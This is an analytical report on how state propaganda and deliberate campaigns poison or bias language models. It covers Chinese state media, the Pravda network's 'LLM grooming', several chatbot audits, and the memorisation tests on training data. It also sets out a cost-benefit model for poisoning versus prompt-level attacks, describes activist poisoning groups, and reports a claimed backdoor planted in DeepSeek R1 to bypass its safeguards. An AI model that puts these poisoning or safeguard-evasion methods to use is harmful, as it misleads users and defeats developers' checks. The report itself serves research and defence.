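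These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer description counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy. GPT-4o and Claude Opus also each judged their own answers, but corrections based on human ratings changed the results little. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, describes a later round with newer models, in which a panel of six judge models from several companies sees the answers in random order.

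The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had actually asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a separate sample of 98 Chinese-language WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as an essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A favourable slant could therefore also reach people who read what the model writes but have never used a chatbot.

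A chatbot could debunk a government's false stories and still praise its institutions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of popular chatbots on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo worked on the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

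### Press freedom in 37 countries

If the explanation is right, the same effect should appear in some other countries. The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so that its own media would supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's politics, in both its main language and English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

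The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave answers more favourable to its government in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were more critical. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for the comparison, and when they used other measures of media freedom.

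Only ten of the 37 countries, among them Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan, fell into the index's two worst categories. These countries also differ from Sweden or Denmark in many ways besides press freedom. To test whether models are simply more positive about everything in some languages, the researchers asked in each language about the United States, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Questions about China gave a less clear result, because the models' answers were also somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

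The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and all the models it studied were obsolete by the time it appeared. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, in Good Authority, reports that the researchers repeated their analyses with current models and the findings held. A new comparison of 38 countries using GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom.

### Other explanations

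People in China may write cautiously because they fear punishment, and censors delete some of what they write. Many also support their government. Ordinary Chinese web text could therefore make a model more favourable to it even without newspaper articles. The Llama experiment suggests it does, because general web text raised favourability even after the researchers had removed text resembling official articles. The original model's answer to a question about China's local elections was that they were fair "to a certain extent". After training on general web text, its answer was that they were fair, without qualification, and that China has a multi-party electoral system.

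Scripted news had a larger effect than general web text, so official articles probably have some effect of their own. But we can't tell from the differences between Chinese and English answers how much of the bias comes from those articles and how much from censorship, self-censorship or sincere support. Waight and colleagues have stronger evidence that a controlled information environment as a whole influences models than that any particular set of articles does. Their title refers to state control of the media, which is broader than state media and fits this evidence better.

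Translation is a weaker explanation. It might make an answer sound warmer or colder, but the judges saw every pair in both languages. A translation effect should also have appeared in questions about other countries, such as Britain or the United States, and the human judges found almost no average difference for those. A subtler problem is that political words differ slightly in meaning between the two languages. Official Chinese usage, for instance, applies "democracy" to one-party rule. But if a model has learned that usage, this is one way official language influences its answers rather than a rival explanation.

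A model might also infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and adapt its answer to please them. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. Training data could explain this, because Chinese official media tend to cover both governments favourably, but the models could also be guessing at the user's sympathies. To separate the two explanations, researchers could state the user's nationality and views in the prompt while keeping the language the same.

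Post-training that differs by language is the hardest explanation to rule out. If a developer trains a model, mostly in English, to discuss governments critically or neutrally, its English answers may change more than its Chinese ones. Post-training would then account for part of the difference between languages. In their reply to the referee, Waight and colleagues cite evidence that post-training in one language carries over to others, which should narrow the difference. But Chinese instructions weakened the effect in their own experiment, which shows that the language of post-training still matters.

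But if Chinese and English web text described Xi in the same way, and the developer had not trained the model to favour him in Chinese, there would be little extra favourable bias in Chinese for uneven post-training to leave in place. The most plausible account is that controlled text produces a favourable lean during pretraining, and post-training removes less of it in Chinese than in English. To measure how much each contributes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the controlled text, then vary the language of post-training, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model.

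### Influence without intent

Chinese state media's influence on language models is better described as a side effect of propaganda than as data poisoning, which is deliberate by definition. The Publicity Department wrote the scripted articles for Chinese newspaper readers. They date from 2012 to 2022, so nearly all are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but add that it does not require intent, and Good Authority reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

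Intent makes little difference to the user. A chatbot user sees only the answer, whereas a newspaper reader in China can see which paper printed an article. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, discusses the researchers' comparison with laundering, in which official claims lose their connection to the government and appear to be neutral information.

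Intent matters more to a developer, because someone trying to poison a model will rewrite the text to get past a filter, whereas newspapers written for citizens will not change in response. But removing the official text could remove much of what is available in Chinese about Chinese politics. A developer might do better to label the official text's origin or add independent Chinese writing from outside the country.

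This influence may become intentional. Wang (2026), in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*, reports that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, which could affect the view of the world that models convey. A government that supplied data to shape that view would be much closer to poisoning, although exporting openly labelled data differs from hiding it because developers could examine the data and decline to use it.

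### What a deliberate campaign would have to match

After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 622,000 official articles, which matched 3.1 million web documents, an average of five per article. Most of these documents were on sites with no known connection to the government or the news business. A private campaign would have to post about 78 million web comments to place 3.1 million in a finished corpus, if 4% of them got through extraction and filtering, as Graf and colleagues estimate for pages that accept comments, and a comment is much shorter than a news article.

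The Chinese government happened to produce this much text, and nobody has tested how much less would have the same effect. A campaign about an obscure official or a small company might need far less than one about Xi, because it would compete with less existing text.

A government can also increase the official line's share of the training data by censoring other documents. Suppose that 24 of every 100 documents about a leader repeat the official line. If censors remove half of the other 76, the official share rises to 24 of 62, or 39%. An advertiser promoting Citroën lacks this power, since it can add praise but can't delete other people's breakdown reports.

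Official articles also look authoritative because they use polished newspaper prose and repeat key phrases across many outlets. In *Formality is Favored*, newspaper style and agreement with other text both made a model more likely to side with a claim. The government already pays for its newspapers, so any influence on models costs it nothing extra.

Most state outlets are free to read, while independent publishers increasingly block crawlers. Li and colleagues divided the state-funded and state-run outlets in English web crawls into those with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and those under government control. The government-controlled outlets' share of pages from the two groups rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, jumping sharply after mid-2024 as independent outlets blocked crawlers. The figures depend on how one classifies outlets such as Voice of America, and with an older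 classification the share rose from 33% to 82%.

Yet all these outlets together, from every country, supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The amount of text that dominates a subject in Chinese may have little influence in English, and in the Llama experiment the effect on English answers was weaker. Governments have the best chance of biasing a model's answers in languages that few people outside the country write.

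Even there, models often fail to give the official information. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The most common answer was the American schedule, whatever the language. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct local age an estimated 16.8% of the time if 98% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 8% of the time if 60% did. A health ministry may publish its schedule on only a few pages, which is far less text than hundreds of newspapers would produce by repeating it for ten years.

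A government can bias a model far more effectively by controlling its developer than by controlling the press. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has to follow Chinese rules on what its models may say. Its R1 model answered 99% of the researchers' questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in English as well as Chinese.

A government that wants to reach foreign readers can also influence a model's answers through the articles the model retrieves. Li and colleagues had models answer questions about disputed territories after retrieving articles from one country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Unlike these outlets, which have human readers, the Pravda network's websites seem to exist mainly for crawlers.

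## The Pravda network: a campaign apparently aimed at language models

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material, translate it automatically and republish it in dozens of languages. Its sources include the Russian state outlets RT and TASS and pro-Russian Telegram channels. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network began in April 2022, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), and by early 2025 it was targeting 49 countries.

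Most accounts say the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The figure comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. Its researchers counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over two days, 2,134 in all, and scaled up the total. The estimate is rough, because more than half of those articles came from the Serbian-language site. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days. NewsGuard presents the 3.6 million as a count for 2024, although the sample dates from January and February 2025. The number of different stories is much smaller, since the operators can translate one article and send it to dozens of sites with a single click.

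### Evidence of intent

Few people read these sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month and the one about NATO had 1,006, compared with about 14.4 million for RT's main site. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project found the sites unpleasant to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It concluded that the operators might have built the network to flood language models with pro-Russian text, and called this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

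The term covers any attempt to make AI systems more likely to repeat a chosen narrative, whether through training data or web search. That breadth has caused confusion, because when a chatbot finds a Pravda article through web search, people can mistake this for evidence that somebody poisoned its training data.

The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. At a round table there in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media, so he evidently meant training as well as search. The Pravda sites have republished false stories that Dougan promoted, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the network or speaks for its operators.

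The American Sunlight Project also lists two other possible motives, saturating the internet with pro-Russian material and exploiting people's tendency to believe claims they have seen in several places. The second is hard to reconcile with the sites' small readership, unless people find the articles through search results or social media. VIGINUM found that the operators work to raise the sites' position in search results, which would help them reach either human readers or chatbots. The network started seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so its operators probably did not design it for chatbots at first, though they may have expanded it for that purpose. Money is another possible motive, since a contractor paid per article would have reason to produce as much text whether or not it influenced anyone.

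The case that the network was meant to influence language models is therefore plausible but circumstantial. Researchers disagree sharply about whether the network has changed any model's answers.

### Three audits in 2025

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.6% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and did neither in 18.2%. Its analysts had taken 15 false claims that the network had spread and written three prompts for each. The first was a neutral question about the claim, the second assumed it was true, and the third was meant to draw out misinformation, in some cases with instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards.

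Seven months later, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions about Kremlin claims, putting each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

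In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested how often four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state, including openly official ones such as RT and the foreign ministry. He asked questions in five languages about five topics related to the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited at least one such source, but only two links in the whole test led to the Pravda network.

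| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 45, on 15 false claims | 13, on specific and general claims | 15, each in five languages |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Main measure | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the claim | Cites a source attributed to the Russian state |
| Main result | 33.6% | 5.0% | 18% |
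| Links to Pravda sites | In 12.4% of answers | In 8.2% of answers | Two links in total |

### How the questions shaped the results

ISD asked the same chatbots neutral and loaded questions on the same topics, so its results show how much wording matters. The chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that implied a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material to support one. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were of this last kind. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each kind, so its 33.6% cannot be used to estimate the rate for ordinary users. But the chatbots it tested did sometimes give false answers to ordinary questions. When its analysts asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false story as fact.

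How often answers cite Pravda sites also depends on the subject of the question. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Five questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The other five questions came from NewsGuard's audit and produced 14 citations in 160 answers, or about 9%. In NewsGuard's audit, 12.4% of answers linked to Pravda articles. Most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies disappears when only citations on similar subjects are compared.

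Scoring accounts for some of the remaining difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. The Harvard study required each answer to start with yes or no and counted only those that confirmed the claim.

The choice of chatbots also had a large effect. In the Harvard study, 34 answers cited a Pravda site. Grok gave six of them and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none, so Microsoft's Copilot must have given the other 28. Without Copilot, the rate would have been 2% instead of 8%. Chance also affects the results, especially when an auditor asks each question only once. Gemini's answers to the same question disagreed about 17% of the time on whether the false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

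### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, meaning that chatbots cite the network when they search for a story that nobody else has covered. If the network's enormous output had given it general influence, they argue, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

The explanation fits the citations well but does not account for all the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have found the claims elsewhere, absorbed them in training or guessed. The researchers consider guessing unlikely to be the main cause, partly because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they could not rule it out. Counting citations also cannot show what a model learned in training.

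Data voids and grooming can also occur together. An operator who invents a story creates a void, as the inventor of the Apollo-9 wristband did. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody could do this deliberately, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies popular and obscure stories alike instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. Such indiscriminate copying is weak evidence against intent, because when copying and translation cost almost nothing, an operator can publish everything and let some of it fill voids. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, likewise argues that the Harvard results do not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, since false stories do best on obscure subjects until somebody rebuts them.

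All three audits mainly measured retrieval, and training could hardly explain some of NewsGuard's examples. The Azov story appeared on a Pravda site on 20 February 2025, and Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) announced the audit's results on 6 March in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Two weeks is too short for the article to have reached the chatbots through training, and some of them linked to it. NewsGuard's claim that the outputs of Western AI systems now incorporate 3.6 million articles goes far beyond its evidence, which is that the chatbots cited 92 different articles.

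To test whether the network influenced a model through its training data, researchers would have to turn off web search and ask about claims that only the network had spread. They could then compare the answers of a model trained before the network expanded with those of a similar model trained afterwards.

### Audits from the second half of 2026

Newer audits are larger, but their results vary even more widely. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December 2026, Greene and Shapiro used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

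The lower rate for ordinary questions in Greene and Shapiro's own study suggests that earlier audits exaggerated the problem more because of which questions they asked than because they asked too few. Greene and Shapiro mainly blame the small samples, but a small sample makes a result less certain and does not by itself push it upwards. A million prompts written to elicit falsehoods would presumably still produce a high figure.

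The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, chose its questions in the opposite way. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, it sometimes answered that Russia had and sometimes that there was no evidence for it.

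Two other tests fall between these extremes. In the NPR test that Huo reported, researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false claims, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. In a study by the British think tank Demos, five models gave 3,000 answers about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the story and 52% debunked it, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their source.

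*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, suggests that data voids explain less than the Harvard study implied. The study, conducted for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where there was no data void. The answers were still generally factual.

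ISD had found little difference between languages, but it did not test Russian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations in Latvia, and most came from Russian state media and institutions. Citations did not increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to how assistants select sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. Data voids may still explain why a chatbot sometimes cites an obscure Pravda page, but not why Russian speakers get so much state media.

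### What reached the training data

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for the network in training data instead of chatbot answers. It searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's main English-language domain. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 such pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

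DFRLab found that the Pravda site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that a crawler can work through without having to discover every link, and points crawlers to it. Many ordinary sites do the same to attract search engines, so the sitemap shows that the operators want crawlers to find their pages, but not that they are targeting language models in particular.

By contrast, a Chinese influence operation called Glassbridge made many of its pages almost impossible to archive. Its sites load their articles with a program that runs in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. Common Crawl could read the operation's paid press releases, which did not depend on such programs.

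Forty thousand pages is a thousandfold increase but still a tiny share of the archive. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. The pages would also have to pass a developer's filters. If they passed Dolma 3's simple rules and quality check as often as the pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 5,000 would remain. Removing duplicates could reduce that number further, although software that matches text would miss translations.

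Even if the network's pages make up a small share of a model's training data, they could still affect its answers about stories that only the network publishes. DFRLab expects the pages to skew models' answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document experiment, although that experiment tested only backdoors activated by a trigger.

### Memorised articles as evidence

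A page's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that any developer trained on it. To look for more direct evidence, DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a published article and let it continue. A model that produces the rest almost word for word has almost certainly trained on that article or a copy of it. A base model suits this test better than a finished assistant, because post-training can prevent an assistant from reciting text.

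One RT article repeated the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it nearly verbatim. The model did the same with a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster promoting its documentary about the Iraq War.

The researchers then tested articles from RRN, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but the model reproduced none of the text they tested. DFRLab takes this as proof that archiving does not guarantee training, and Meta's filters may have removed the site. But models seldom memorise text they have seen only a few times, so Llama may have been trained on many RRN articles without being able to reproduce any of them. Unlike the 17 copies of the RT article, the RRN figure covers a whole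 site and does not show how often any one article was repeated.

A model that can recite an RT article will not necessarily present its claims as true. It may also be able to continue a fact-check of the same story, and the experiment did not test how a finished assistant would answer questions about the laboratories. The experiment also relied on a few chosen texts, far fewer than the study of Chinese state media used.

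The test could not measure the Pravda network's effect, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network had produced most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl began archiving the English site in large numbers. Developers rarely release base models of that size, so DFRLab had no suitable newer one to test. There is good evidence that the network's text has reached a major source of training data, but no published demonstration that a model learned a false claim from it.

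The network may also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab and the research company CheckFirst found Wikipedia articles that linked to Pravda sites (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*). A link does not by itself put the Pravda page into a training set, but an editor who cites the page may also repeat its claims in the Wikipedia article, and developers trust Wikipedia more than the Pravda sites.

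### Whether only retraining can remove it

According to DFRLab, a developer can stop an assistant from retrieving a page by blocking its domain, but once a model has learned harmful content, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Both claims are simpler than the evidence supports.

Later training can change what a model says without erasing everything it learned. Corrective examples almost eliminated one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. The false claims the network spread are also easier to test for than an unknown trigger, because NewsGuard has catalogued 207 of them. Developers could test a model on each claim and train it to correct the ones it repeats.

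This would not guarantee complete removal. One suppressed backdoor returned after poisoned preference training, and when Alber and colleagues tried to repair a model with medical questions, its harmful answers did not fall significantly. Training a model for a friendly audience does not replace correcting specific claims. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most strongly.

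More honest text may also help. Huo cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers about false stories. Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a particular text's influence, but only if the developer first finds every copy.

Some developers instead filter their data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites from its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because most of it comes from inside Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish.

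A blocklist of sites is useful but misses a great deal, because the Pravda operators keep adding domains and the stories they copy also remain on the original sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked pages, many of which were on mainstream sites. Language models that classified pages by their text did better, but smaller ones often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it.

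Blocking has the same weakness at the retrieval stage, where it is supposed to be easy. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the Kremlin's claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

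## When poisoning is worth attempting, and for whom

Whether poisoning is worth attempting depends largely on how long the attacker can wait and what else they could do with the money. The operators of the Pravda network can keep publishing without knowing whether any model has learned from their articles, because machine translation costs almost nothing and the articles may turn up in web searches anyway. A company with one product to sell can't wait as long for results.

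### A test of costs and benefits

Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the chances that an outsider's text enters the training set, that the model learns from it, that the effect survives post-training and that it appears in users' answers, each assuming success at the ones before it. A successful attack changes *N* answers a month for *T* useful months, and each changed answer is worth *v* to the attacker. If the campaign costs *C*, the attacker can expect to gain

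*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *N* × *T* × *v* − *C*.

Poisoning is worth attempting only if this figure is positive and exceeds the expected gain from a prompt-level attack. The same formula gives that gain if the four chances are replaced with one, the chance that the assistant finds the text and repeats it.

The table applies the formula to two attackers, using only invented figures. One is a company that makes a phone case and will sell it for three months. The other is a government that wants assistants to describe a disputed border its way, in a language with few speakers, for the next ten years.

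| | Company, poisoning | Company, prompt-level | Government, poisoning | Government, prompt-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 3% | 60% | 9.6% | 50% |
| Changed answers a month | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Useful months | 3 | 3 | 108 | 120 |
| Value of a changed answer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Expected value | $900 | $18,000 | $415,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Cost | $5,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $2,400,000 |
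| Expected gain | −$4,100 | $16,000 | $215,000 | $0 |

The company's 3% comes from the earlier Citroën example. The government's 9.6% is the product of 80%, 60%, 40% and 50%. The government's chances are better because little other text in that language competes with its claim.

The table uses the best case for the company's poisoning campaign, in which a new model comes out on the day the phone case goes on sale. If the company only starts posting that day, the case will probably have left the shops before a model trained on the posts comes out, in which case *T* is zero. Even with perfect timing, poisoning would need a 70% chance of success to match the prompt-level attack.

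The government waits a year for the first poisoned model and then has nine years to benefit. The long horizon alone doesn't make poisoning worthwhile, because the government would lose about $70,000 if its chance were 3%, like the company's. Poisoning is also better than the prompt-level attack only if keeping the government's pages prominent in search results costs more than about $18,000 a month. The cost in the table is $20,000 a month.

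If developers released one model a year for nine years, and each had an independent 9.6% chance of learning the claim, the chance that at least one would learn it would be about 60% (1 − 0.904⁹). But the chances are linked, since a filter that rejects the government's text one year will probably reject it the next.

A government rarely has to choose between the two attacks, though, because the articles it publishes for search can also end up in training data at almost no extra cost. Even a 1% chance of success, worth about $43,000 in this example, is enough to justify that cost.

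### Where poisoning has the advantage

Some programs use a model without web search, for instance to sort customer complaints or to answer questions on a phone with no internet connection. An outsider who can't get text into the model's input can influence its answers only through training.

Poisoning can also reach many people through open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can correct the version on its own website but can't recall the copies. Other companies build new models from these copies, and in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments a planted advertisement passed from one model to the next through distillation. But many companies fine-tune the copy they download, which may weaken a planted preference.

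Some developers publish their training data too. Graf and colleagues point out that these developers name their sources and share their filtering software, so an attacker can study the process in advance, though it is unclear how much this helps. Publishing the data also lets outsiders check it for poison, as Waight and colleagues did when they searched CulturaX for Chinese official text.

An assistant's blocklist applies only to pages the assistant looks up. The model may still learn from blocked text during training if the developer doesn't use the same list to filter the training data, or if other sites have copied the text.

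Graf and colleagues also expect attackers to find it easier to saturate the web in languages with little text, and they worry for groups that train models in those languages. But an attack in such a language reaches fewer people, which matters less to a government disputing one border than to a shoe company. A shortage of text also helps prompt-level attacks, as the Apollo-9 wristband showed, so it favours poisoning only when the attacker has some other reason to avoid search.

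Such a reason might be secrecy, or a wish for the claim to outlast the page it came from.

### Advertisers and their competitors

Advertisers are already trying to influence chatbots, mostly through search. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides, which some people take as unproven health treatments, spammed a Reddit forum to do this.

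Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider money a weak motive for tampering with a leading model, because criminals can earn more with less skill through ransomware or by stealing the model. They describe a scheme in which an attacker first buys a company's shares, then makes investment funds' models rate them more highly. The attacker would have to guess how closely the funds follow a model's advice, and buy at the right time without attracting regulators' attention.

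Comparing poisoning with ransomware is of little use for understanding ordinary advertisers, such as car makers, because they aren't choosing between the two. Companies that expect to sell the same brand in ten years can wait for a poisoned model, but most of them are well known, and the existing text about them makes the attack harder. A new firm in an obscure trade has less existing text to overcome, but it may have closed or changed its products by the time the model comes out.

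A company could instead try to harm a rival. Das and colleagues found hostility easier to plant than praise, which improves the odds, but the attacker has to share the benefit with the rival's other competitors. In a market of ten equal brands, if one loses 900 sales because of a false story, the other nine gain about 100 each, though only one of them paid for the attack. In a market with two main firms, such as Boeing and Airbus, the attacker would gain nearly all the lost sales but would also be the obvious suspect.

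### Governments

Banerjee and Aarne rate governments as the most likely to secretly alter an AI model. Governments have money and skilled staff, and some have sabotaged foreign technology, including nuclear programmes. The main deterrent is that investigators might identify the government responsible, which could lead to sanctions or retaliation.

Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of hidden change, because testers can find it by repeatedly asking a model about sensitive subjects, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive during tests. But finding a bias doesn't remove it, and they acknowledge that developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training texts and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Testers also have to use the right language. Waight and colleagues got more favourable answers about China's government from commercial models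 in Chinese than in English, so someone testing only in English would have missed them.

Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning through the public web "spray and pray" because its results are so uncertain. That may be acceptable to a government that wants a model's answers to lean generally in its favour, but it is much less useful to one that needs a specific result, such as an enemy drone that refuses to attack vehicles with a certain marking. A government with such a specific aim would do better to recruit somebody inside the company that trains the model. Terrorist groups might also try, but Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public data.

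### Opponents of AI

Some people want to poison models to damage the AI industry rather than promote a product or a government. Poison Fountain, the project that supplies websites with faulty text and code for crawlers to collect, began in January 2026. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major American AI companies, a claim from a source who spoke to the technology site The Register.

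General damage is harder to achieve than a backdoor because, as Halder and colleagues found, it depends on the poisoned share of the training data. In the simplest version of their theory, poison that makes up a millionth of the data does a million times less damage than poison that makes up a thousandth. A developer would also probably notice a serious loss of quality in its routine tests.

Some of Poison Fountain's material could have reached training sets, because the filters that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested let through some of its text and most of its code. But nobody has shown that this material made any model worse.

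A second group, organised on Reddit, invents stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, calls it r/poison and reports that it started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, calls it r/poisonai. In one of the group's stories, Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after his vice-president, JD Vance, bit him. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo about this got an AI summary stating that Trump was dead.

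The story almost certainly reached DuckDuckGo's model through a web search, although Gray writes that the model "absorbed" it. Dellinger reported the error on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, and at least one of the models Dellinger lists, Mistral Small 3, had come out more than a year earlier.

Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told Gray that these attacks are "pretty effective" and that a brand might call the same activity a campaign. The rabies story is evidence that the attacks work on search, but not that they work on training. Reddit told Gray that recent improvements to its defences had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments.

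Activists may care more about publicity than about any lasting effect on a model. Volunteers work for free, and the rabies story reached the press even though the false summary did not last. Judged by publicity, the attempt was worthwhile, whether or not it would pass a cost-benefit test for poisoning.

The closest thing to a real effect on a trained model comes from Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who was trying to remove a model's restrictions. According to Banerjee and Aarne, who rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, text that Pliny had placed in public code repositories backdoored DeepSeek R1, so that users could get around its safeguards. To confirm that training caused the effect, a tester would have to reproduce it with web search turned off. Even if confirmed, the effect would be a backdoor rather than a bias in everyone's answers.

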